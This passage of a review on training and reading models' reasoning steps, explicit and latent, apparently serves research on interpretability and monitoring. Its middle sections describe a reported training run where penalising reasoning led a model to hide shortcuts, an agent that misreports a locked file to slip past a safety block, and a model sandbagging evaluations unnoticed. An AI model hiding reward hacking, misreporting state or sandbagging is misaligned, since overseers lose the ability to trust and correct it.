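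Whether swapped or correct records work better can depend on the amount of training data. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mazes with randomly placed walls. With 500,000 of these mazes, training on swapped records produced valid paths for 89.1% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for correct records. With 50,000 mazes, in the earlier version, correct records did better, with 47.0% compared with 23.4% for swapped records.

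Sometimes neither correct nor swapped records help. The earlier version includes a test on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The model that wrote only its moves solved 18.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 1.1% for the model with correct records and 2.3% for the model with swapped records.

### Why the wrong steps might help

It is still unclear why irrelevant steps improve the paths so much. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes two competing explanations for why written steps help in general. The steps may contain useful information, or the extra tokens may give the model more computation before it answers. Swapped records fit the second explanation better, but they still teach the model how cells connect and what a search looks like. A model trained only on paths gets much less practice with both.

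Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the records in a set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. They conclude that the records must be consistent to help, but need not be correct. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use the same result in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* to argue that such text should not be called reasoning.

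Another possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that models trained on correct records do rely on them. A correct record contains the path, so a model can learn to read it from there. A swapped record doesn't, so the model has to learn to find the path from the maze itself. If half the records are correct and half are swapped, neither method works every time. If this explanation is right, the two types of training lead to similar accuracy by different methods, and the success of training on swapped records isn't evidence of how a model uses correct ones.

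### How closely the steps fit the paths

When the model trained on correct records found the right path through a familiar maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues would expect 100% from a model that had learned the algorithm, so they treat the 2.3% of right paths with invalid traces as evidence that valid traces and right paths are only loosely connected.

That is a very strict standard. At five tokens per step, a trace of 2,500 tokens has 500 steps. For 97.7% of such traces to be free of errors, the model can make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps. The checker requires the path to match the steps, so a wrong path always comes with an invalid trace. Out of 100 familiar mazes, then, the model gets both the path and the trace right in about 78, gets both wrong in about 20, and finds the right path after an invalid search in only about 2.

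The fit gets worse as the mazes get harder. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose search records had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with longer and shorter records.

| Length of the A* record | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens (easier) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
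| 3,500 to 4,000 (harder) | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 (hardest) | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the hardest mazes, almost half of the correct paths came after a search trace with at least one error. The checker doesn't distinguish a trace with one wrong cell from complete nonsense, so some of these traces may still have helped the model find the path. But a reader can't assume from a correct path that the search behind it was sound.

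The length of a trace isn't a reliable sign of difficulty either. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer traces for mazes that took A* longer, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, which it couldn't solve, the correlation was 0.02.

To find out whether the model gets its path from its trace, a tester would have to run the intervention test described earlier.

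The maze results apply to belief states only by analogy. The step "create 2 1 c1 c1" implies that cell (2, 1) is free and one move from the start, but the record as a whole reproduces a procedure. A belief state lists what is true at one point without specifying how the model derived it. The models were also small and trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary language before they trained it on the mazes.

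The closest equivalent for a breakpoint model would be to swap the belief labels between stories. But there would be little improvement for the swapped labels to match, because training on correct labels did not make the 2022 models much better at answering questions.

### Rewarding only the final path

Developers often train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers regardless of what the trace contains. Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model this way on 10,000 new mazes. Their method, GRPO, has the model try each maze several times and makes the more successful attempts more likely.

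| Earlier training | Right paths, before and after | Valid traces among right paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records, no loops | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Swapped records, no loops | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Correct records, random walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Swapped records, random walls | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

After reinforcement learning, all four models found more correct paths, but their traces hardly improved, and one model's traces got much worse. The model trained on correct records for mazes with random walls found a correct path with a valid trace in about 46% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 39% afterwards. Correct paths with invalid traces rose from 11% of mazes to 50%, so all of the model's gain came from mazes where its written search contained an error.

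One would expect this if the reward for a correct path is the same whether the search before it was valid or broken. On mazes without loops, the traces stayed mostly valid even though validity wasn't rewarded, so outcome rewards don't always damage the trace. A developer who wants people to read the steps has to measure their validity separately, because rising accuracy doesn't show whether the steps have become worse.

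### The same test on questions about texts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* with models that had already learned ordinary language. They used rules to write a short trace for each question. Each trace named the type of question, then quoted the facts needed to answer it.

In one example, a text lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs with their dates. The question is where he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the question type as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the program chose the wrong question type and irrelevant facts, but kept the right answer.

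A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on incorrect traces, produced a trace that listed Hasratyan's work for a Royal Air Force college in February 1959 as a fact needed for the answer. It then gave the right answer, the museum. Anyone who read the trace as an explanation of that answer would be misled.

Bhambri and colleagues used three datasets: CoTemp QA, which has date questions like this one; MARCO, which has real Bing search queries; and 11 of the 20 bAbI tasks. The table shows how many final answers were right.

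| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Neither type of trace was consistently better. Correct traces did better on MARCO, incorrect ones did better on the questions about dates, and on bAbI both models did best with no traces. When Bhambri and colleagues repeated the CoTemp test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it got 82.9% right with answers only, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones.

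The bAbI results are the most relevant to breakpoint training, which has used the same kind of story. Both models trained on correct traces answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, but quoted the right facts for only 24.7%. So for at least 69.7% of the questions, the model answered correctly without quoting the right facts in its trace. Strict scoring may explain part of this gap, since a bAbI question typically needs about three supporting sentences and a trace that quotes only two of them may count as wrong.

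Bhambri and colleagues also tested statistically for a link between correct traces and correct answers. They found no significant link and concluded that the two are independent, but failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists. The test also covered only models trained on incorrect traces, whose training didn't teach them to connect the two, so it doesn't show that traces and answers are independent in models trained on correct traces.

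### Which traces people find readable

In a second part of the study, 100 people rated four types of trace for questions about dates. The first type came from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model whose traces are long and repetitive. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote the second and third types, which were summaries and explanations of the R1 traces. The fourth type was the correct traces generated using rules. Each participant saw five examples of a single type and rated them from 1 to 5.

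| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me see why the model reached its conclusion (higher is better) | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mentally demanding (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People clearly preferred the rule-written traces to R1's. But when Bhambri and colleagues trained four models on the traces, R1's worked best for three of them, and the rule-written ones generally led to the lowest accuracy. The researchers recommend that developers keep the text used for training separate from the text shown to users.

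That recommendation has a drawback. If the model trains on one text and shows people another, the second text may not describe how the model got its answer, even if the model is accurate and the text is clear.

The ratings also measure participants' impressions. Participants gave the rule-written traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them see why the model reached its conclusion, although a program had written those traces from the known answer. Short, clear steps can look like the reason for an answer even when they aren't. Belief states are also short and clear, so readers may trust them more than they should.

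The comparison isn't entirely fair to R1, because the rule-written traces contain only a question type and a quotation. Readers might have found any two short statements easier than pages of text. With five examples per person, all on questions about dates, the study can't show how people would cope with longer chains of steps.

### Penalties on what the model writes

The models above imitated steps someone else chose. A developer can also reward or punish the steps a model writes itself, which creates a different problem.

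Google reported a case of this in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that recognises the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng quotes on the forum LessWrong (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

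During the run, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader who relied on the written reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem was shrinking.

The 61% drop applies to words, and it probably overstates how many open admissions disappeared. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80, only 10% fewer than at the start. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, but apparently in fewer or less obvious words.

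To see why such a penalty has this effect, suppose that a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5 points.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty more rewarding than an open shortcut, as the developer wanted, but it makes a silent shortcut the most rewarding option. If the model ever tries a silent shortcut, training will favour it, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

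The model may have stopped mentioning shortcuts for a more innocent reason, such as no longer needing to write them out after practice. This is less likely because in a similar run, where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is a single comparison on a small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

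### Imitating true labels is different

Breakpoint training doesn't create this incentive, because it trains the model to reproduce the correct truth value of each proposition. The model can't do better by leaving a proposition out, since the developer decides which ones it has to judge.

This holds only where the synthetic annotations are correct. Even then, a model trained by imitation can write true beliefs that its answer doesn't depend on, and one trained with a penalty can omit what it did from its text.

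A developer could also bring the incentive back by accident. For example, an agent might report its beliefs before each action, and a safety program might block the action whenever the agent reports that a file is locked. If training rewards only finished tasks, the agent will get more reward by reporting locked files as unlocked. The developer could prevent this by continuing to train the reports on the true state of the files, or by excluding the reports from the reward calculation. The true state is easy to get in a simulator, and often in a real computer system.

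### Facts about the world and motives of the model

People who monitor AI systems often want to know what a model is trying to do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend research on monitoring written reasoning for intent to misbehave, but warn that the opportunity to monitor it this way may be fragile. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a leading reasoning model often openly stated in its traces how it would subvert the task, and that another model, GPT-4o, was very effective at spotting this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written planning.

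The belief states that breakpoint models output contain no such plans. Their propositions describe things like who has the apple or whether the telephone has power. A proposition can describe a motive, such as "John wants the apple", but it is the motive of a character in the story, not of the model.

Facts can still help someone judge what a model did. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and it reports these beliefs before announcing that the bug is fixed:

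| Proposition | Belief |
|---|---|
| The program passes the visible tests | true |
| The program looks up the expected outputs in a table | true |
| The program works for new inputs | false |

The announcement contradicts the agent's beliefs, so a reader has reason to reject the repair even without knowing why the agent made the announcement. The agent may have thought its task was to pass the tests, or it may have computed the announcement without using these beliefs.

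This gap would be hard to fill by adding a proposition such as "The agent intends to mislead the user". A simulator records where every object is but not what the agent intends, so nobody could supply reliable labels. If a developer assumed good intentions and marked the proposition false in every training example, the model would learn to always answer "false", and would still do so if it later learned to mislead people.

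## Can intermediate steps be supervised when the reasoning is not written out?

Developers can supervise unwritten intermediate steps, at least in small models, by training the model's hidden states on labels for those steps. A readout can then often recover the steps. It is less clear whether the model's answer depends on the recovered steps.

### Repeated layers in OpenAI's Astra

*Latent reasoning* is multi-step computation in hidden states that a model doesn't write out as text. It drew a lot of attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of the model uses a technique called *recurrent depth*, which The Information had reported first. The model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces the next token. If a block has 10 layers and the model runs it four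 times, the model does 40 layers of computation with the parameters of 10, and none of the intermediate results appear as text.

Reusing layers doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, as the machine-learning writer Raschka points out. Kahn therefore goes too far in writing that the final answer is the only readable output of such a model. Reusing layers adds computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers does. A model that computes more before each token may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

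OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that this is reassuring, since a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The main risk it identifies is that a developer might later increase the number of loops with little or no extra training.

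OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces are less likely to include incriminating information, and when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI does not attribute this to recurrent depth. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives several other causes, including better pretraining, which has made models much more capable without any written reasoning. Hidden steps would therefore matter even if no model used recurrent depth.

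### Two ways to train a hidden step

In most experiments with step labels, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as if it were the next token, perhaps six times, before it writes an answer. Each vector can take the place of a written step. This design differs from the one reported for Astra.

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Chen, Leong and colleagues compared ways to train such vectors. They mainly used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 386,000 school mathematics problems with steps in the form of equations. In one problem, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The labelled steps are 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240 and 600 − 240 = 360. (The third step assumes that nobody got both, which the problem doesn't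 say.)

*Trajectory supervision* guides how the hidden states follow each other. Training starts with written steps and replaces them with hidden vectors one at a time, beginning with the first. Once it has replaced k of the T steps, the loss is

L_trajectory = − Σⱼ log P(Sⱼ | x, L₁ … Lₖ, Sₖ₊₁ … Sⱼ₋₁), for j from k + 1 to T

where x is the problem, each L is the hidden vector for a step, and each S is a written step. When k is 2, the model computes two hidden vectors and then has to write "180 + 60 = 240". This is easier if the vectors contain 180 and 60, so training pushes that information into them. After the last replacement, only the answer still has a label.

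*Space supervision* makes each hidden state contain its own step. In the more successful version, a second language model, the decoder D, receives a hidden vector and has to write out the matching step:

L_space = − Σₜ log D(Sₜ | Lₜ), for t from 1 to k

The full loss is L_trajectory + λL_space, where λ sets the weight of L_space. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, but a developer could keep it as a readout.

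The other version pushes each hidden vector towards the average of the vectors for the step's tokens. This average ignores the order of the tokens, so it is the same for "10 − 3" and "3 − 10". Even when Chen and colleagues gave a model the exact averages for the correct steps, which normally include the answer, it got only 41.2% of the problems right.

| Training on GSM8K-Aug | Right answers |
|---|---|
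| Answers only, no hidden steps | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps, answers only | 18.3% |
| Hidden steps with decoder, no trajectory supervision | 18.2% |
| Trajectory supervision | 31.2% |
| Trajectory supervision and averages | 23.2% |
| Trajectory supervision and decoder, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| Trajectory supervision and decoder, two vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

Adding hidden steps without step labels did not help, although it gave the model more computation. The learning signal from the answer was much weaker for the later hidden vectors than for the first.

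Chen and colleagues also froze the trained models and used a probe to write out each step from its vector. They conclude that the amount of information the probe can recover strictly limits accuracy, but one of their models doesn't fit this conclusion. The steps were hardest to recover from the model with trajectory supervision and averages, yet it got more answers right than any model without trajectory supervision. It may have used information that the probe couldn't recover, or the step labels may have taught it to rely less on its hidden steps.

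Training a decoder without trajectory supervision didn't improve the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model stores each step for the decoder but works out its answer some other way. If so, it has the same weakness as a breakpoint model with separate outputs for beliefs and answers. Their probe results support this explanation only weakly, because the steps were just slightly easier to recover from this model than from the one without a decoder.

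### Thoughts written while reading

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method, Thinking States, that keeps the steps in words but leaves them out of the text that the main model processes. In one example, a coin starts as heads, then Alice flips it, and then Bob flips it. The steps are "heads", "tails" and "heads", and each belongs to the earliest point in the text where a reader could work it out, much like a breakpoint.

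The model processes the text in chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small generator takes the vectors from one of the last layers and writes a short text, called a thought, or an end marker if there is nothing to work out. Another small component compresses the thought into a fixed number of vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk's vectors near the first layer. The thought "tails" can then affect how the model processes Bob's flip.

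A breakpoint readout, by contrast, has no effect on later computation. Thinking States is still not a belief bottleneck, because later chunks can also attend directly to the earlier text.

The labels make training much faster. Each thought depends on the ones before it, so without labels the program would have to process the chunks in order and send corrections back through the whole chain. But the annotations supply all the correct thoughts in advance. The program can insert them and process every chunk at once, a technique called *teacher forcing*. The loss is

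L = L_LM + Σᵢ L_T(Zᵢ, Zᵢ*)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and L_T measures how far the generator is from writing the annotated thought Zᵢ* as its own thought Zᵢ. The time for one training update stays nearly constant as the number of chunks grows. With the older method, ten steps take roughly ten times as long.

A program produces the annotations where the task allows it. Otherwise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks where each step of an existing solution belongs. With teacher forcing, the model always trains with correct earlier thoughts, so it gets no practice continuing after a wrong one.

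The table compares Thinking States with ordinary training on answers and on written steps. The first four rows show state-tracking tasks for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained on up to 10 or 40 changes and tested on up to 100. The remaining rows are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A two-hop question requires two facts in a row, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born.

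| Task | Answers only | Written steps | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-valued state, trained on up to 10 changes | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| One two-valued state, up to 40 | 59.6% | 64.4% | 100.0% |
| Several number variables, up to 10 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| Several number variables, up to 40 | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |
| Two-hop questions, facts in the training data | 33.5% | 54.8% | 54.9% |
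| Two-hop questions, facts the model already knew | 31.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| School mathematics | 34.1% | 60.5% | 42.2% |

Thinking States handled long sequences far better than written steps did. The 12.4% for written steps in the first row is suspicious, though, because guessing would give 50%. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer or repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. On two-hop questions, Thinking States matched written steps and was about 1.2 times as fast.

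It did much worse than written steps on mathematics, partly because the question usually comes last. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of them are occupied. The model's thoughts contain the totals of 120 units, 90 occupied and 30 empty, and it answers 30. The correct answer is 2, because the question is how many units are empty on each floor. When Amos and colleagues put the question first in the problems the model had got wrong, overall accuracy rose to 48.7%. This overstates the benefit, because they didn't reorder the problems the model had got right, where the change might have done harm.

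In the building example, readable thoughts also let a reader see that the arithmetic is correct but the model worked out the wrong quantity. The state-tracking results are good indirect evidence that the model uses its thoughts, since models without them did little better than chance on the two-valued task. A direct test would be to change "tails" to "heads" after Alice's flip.

### Finding numbers in hidden vectors

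Hidden steps that are vectors rather than words have to be decoded before people can read them. In *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) trained six hidden vectors to match written steps without assigning each vector to a particular step. To decode each vector, they applied the calculation the model normally uses to choose its next token and listed the most probable tokens. In a problem about sheep, the list for the second vector included 80 and the list for the fourth included 160, which are the intermediate results in the reference solution.

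This is encouraging, but it comes from a few chosen examples, and another of them shows that the right numbers can appear even when the answer is wrong. In it, Janet pays $500 for the material for a brooch, $800 to a jeweller, and then 10% of the total for insurance. The steps are 500 + 800 = 1300, 1300 × 0.1 = 130 and 1300 + 130 = 1430. Both 1300 and 130 appear in the lists for the new method, which gives the right answer, and in the lists for an older method, SIM-CoT, which wrongly answers 1330. Li, Chen and colleagues caution that the lists do not match vectors to steps one to one or show what caused the answer.

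A systematic test would first check whether the model needs its hidden steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for two methods, Coconut and CODI, by stopping the hidden reasoning early. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without hidden steps as with them. For models trained to answer both ways, accuracy also differed by at most 0.4 points between the two.

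On ProntoQA, one of those sets, Chen and colleagues report 97.4% with trajectory supervision and 78.6% with answer-only training. The improvement may therefore come from seeing the steps in training rather than from computing them in hidden vectors at test time.

The models did need their hidden steps on GSM8K-Aug. For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a program to search the ten most likely tokens at every hidden position for a complete labelled solution, with the numbers in each step appearing before its result. When the model's answer was right, the program found such a solution in up to 65% to 93% of cases. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because six positions provide 60 tokens and many of the numbers in school problems are small. Searching the same tokens for the solution to a different problem would show how often chance matches occur.

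They also tested a way to find steps without knowing the correct solution. Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and solves 3, and the decoded tokens suggest the step 10 × 3 = 30. If the tester changes the 3 in the problem to 4, the decoded 30 should become 40. This method produced a confirmed solution for most of the right answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. Hidden steps are therefore hardest to read when the answer is wrong, which is when a reader most needs them. However, failing to find any steps is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

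Changing the problem, like changing a story, doesn't show that the answer depends on the decoded step. To show this, a tester would have to replace the vector that decodes to 80 with one that decodes to 90, leave the problem unchanged, and count how often the answer becomes the one that 90 implies. The test should cover a large random sample of problems, including those the model gets wrong.

### Easier to decode, but less need to write

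Training on step labels can make hidden reasoning easier to decode, but it also makes models better at reasoning without writing out the steps. In Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, trajectory supervision with a decoder made the steps much easier for a probe to recover. It also reduced the accuracy advantage of written steps from about 25 points to 4.

With Li, Chen and colleagues' method for hidden steps, GPT-2 averaged 50.0% accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 46.0% with written steps, and used less than half as many output tokens. Written steps still did better in larger models and on harder problems. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got 38.6% right with written steps and 19.6% with hidden ones. If better training closes that gap, hidden steps will be more efficient, and the main reason left for writing the steps out will be that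 people can read them.

A decoder can recover only the kind of step it was trained on, so it can't fully replace a written trace. If a model took a shortcut, such as copying a number from a hint, a decoder trained on equations would probably still output an equation. Step labels therefore clearly improve inspection only if the model would otherwise have done the same reasoning in hidden states without them. If it would otherwise have written out its steps, readers get a partial translation instead of a text that anyone can check.
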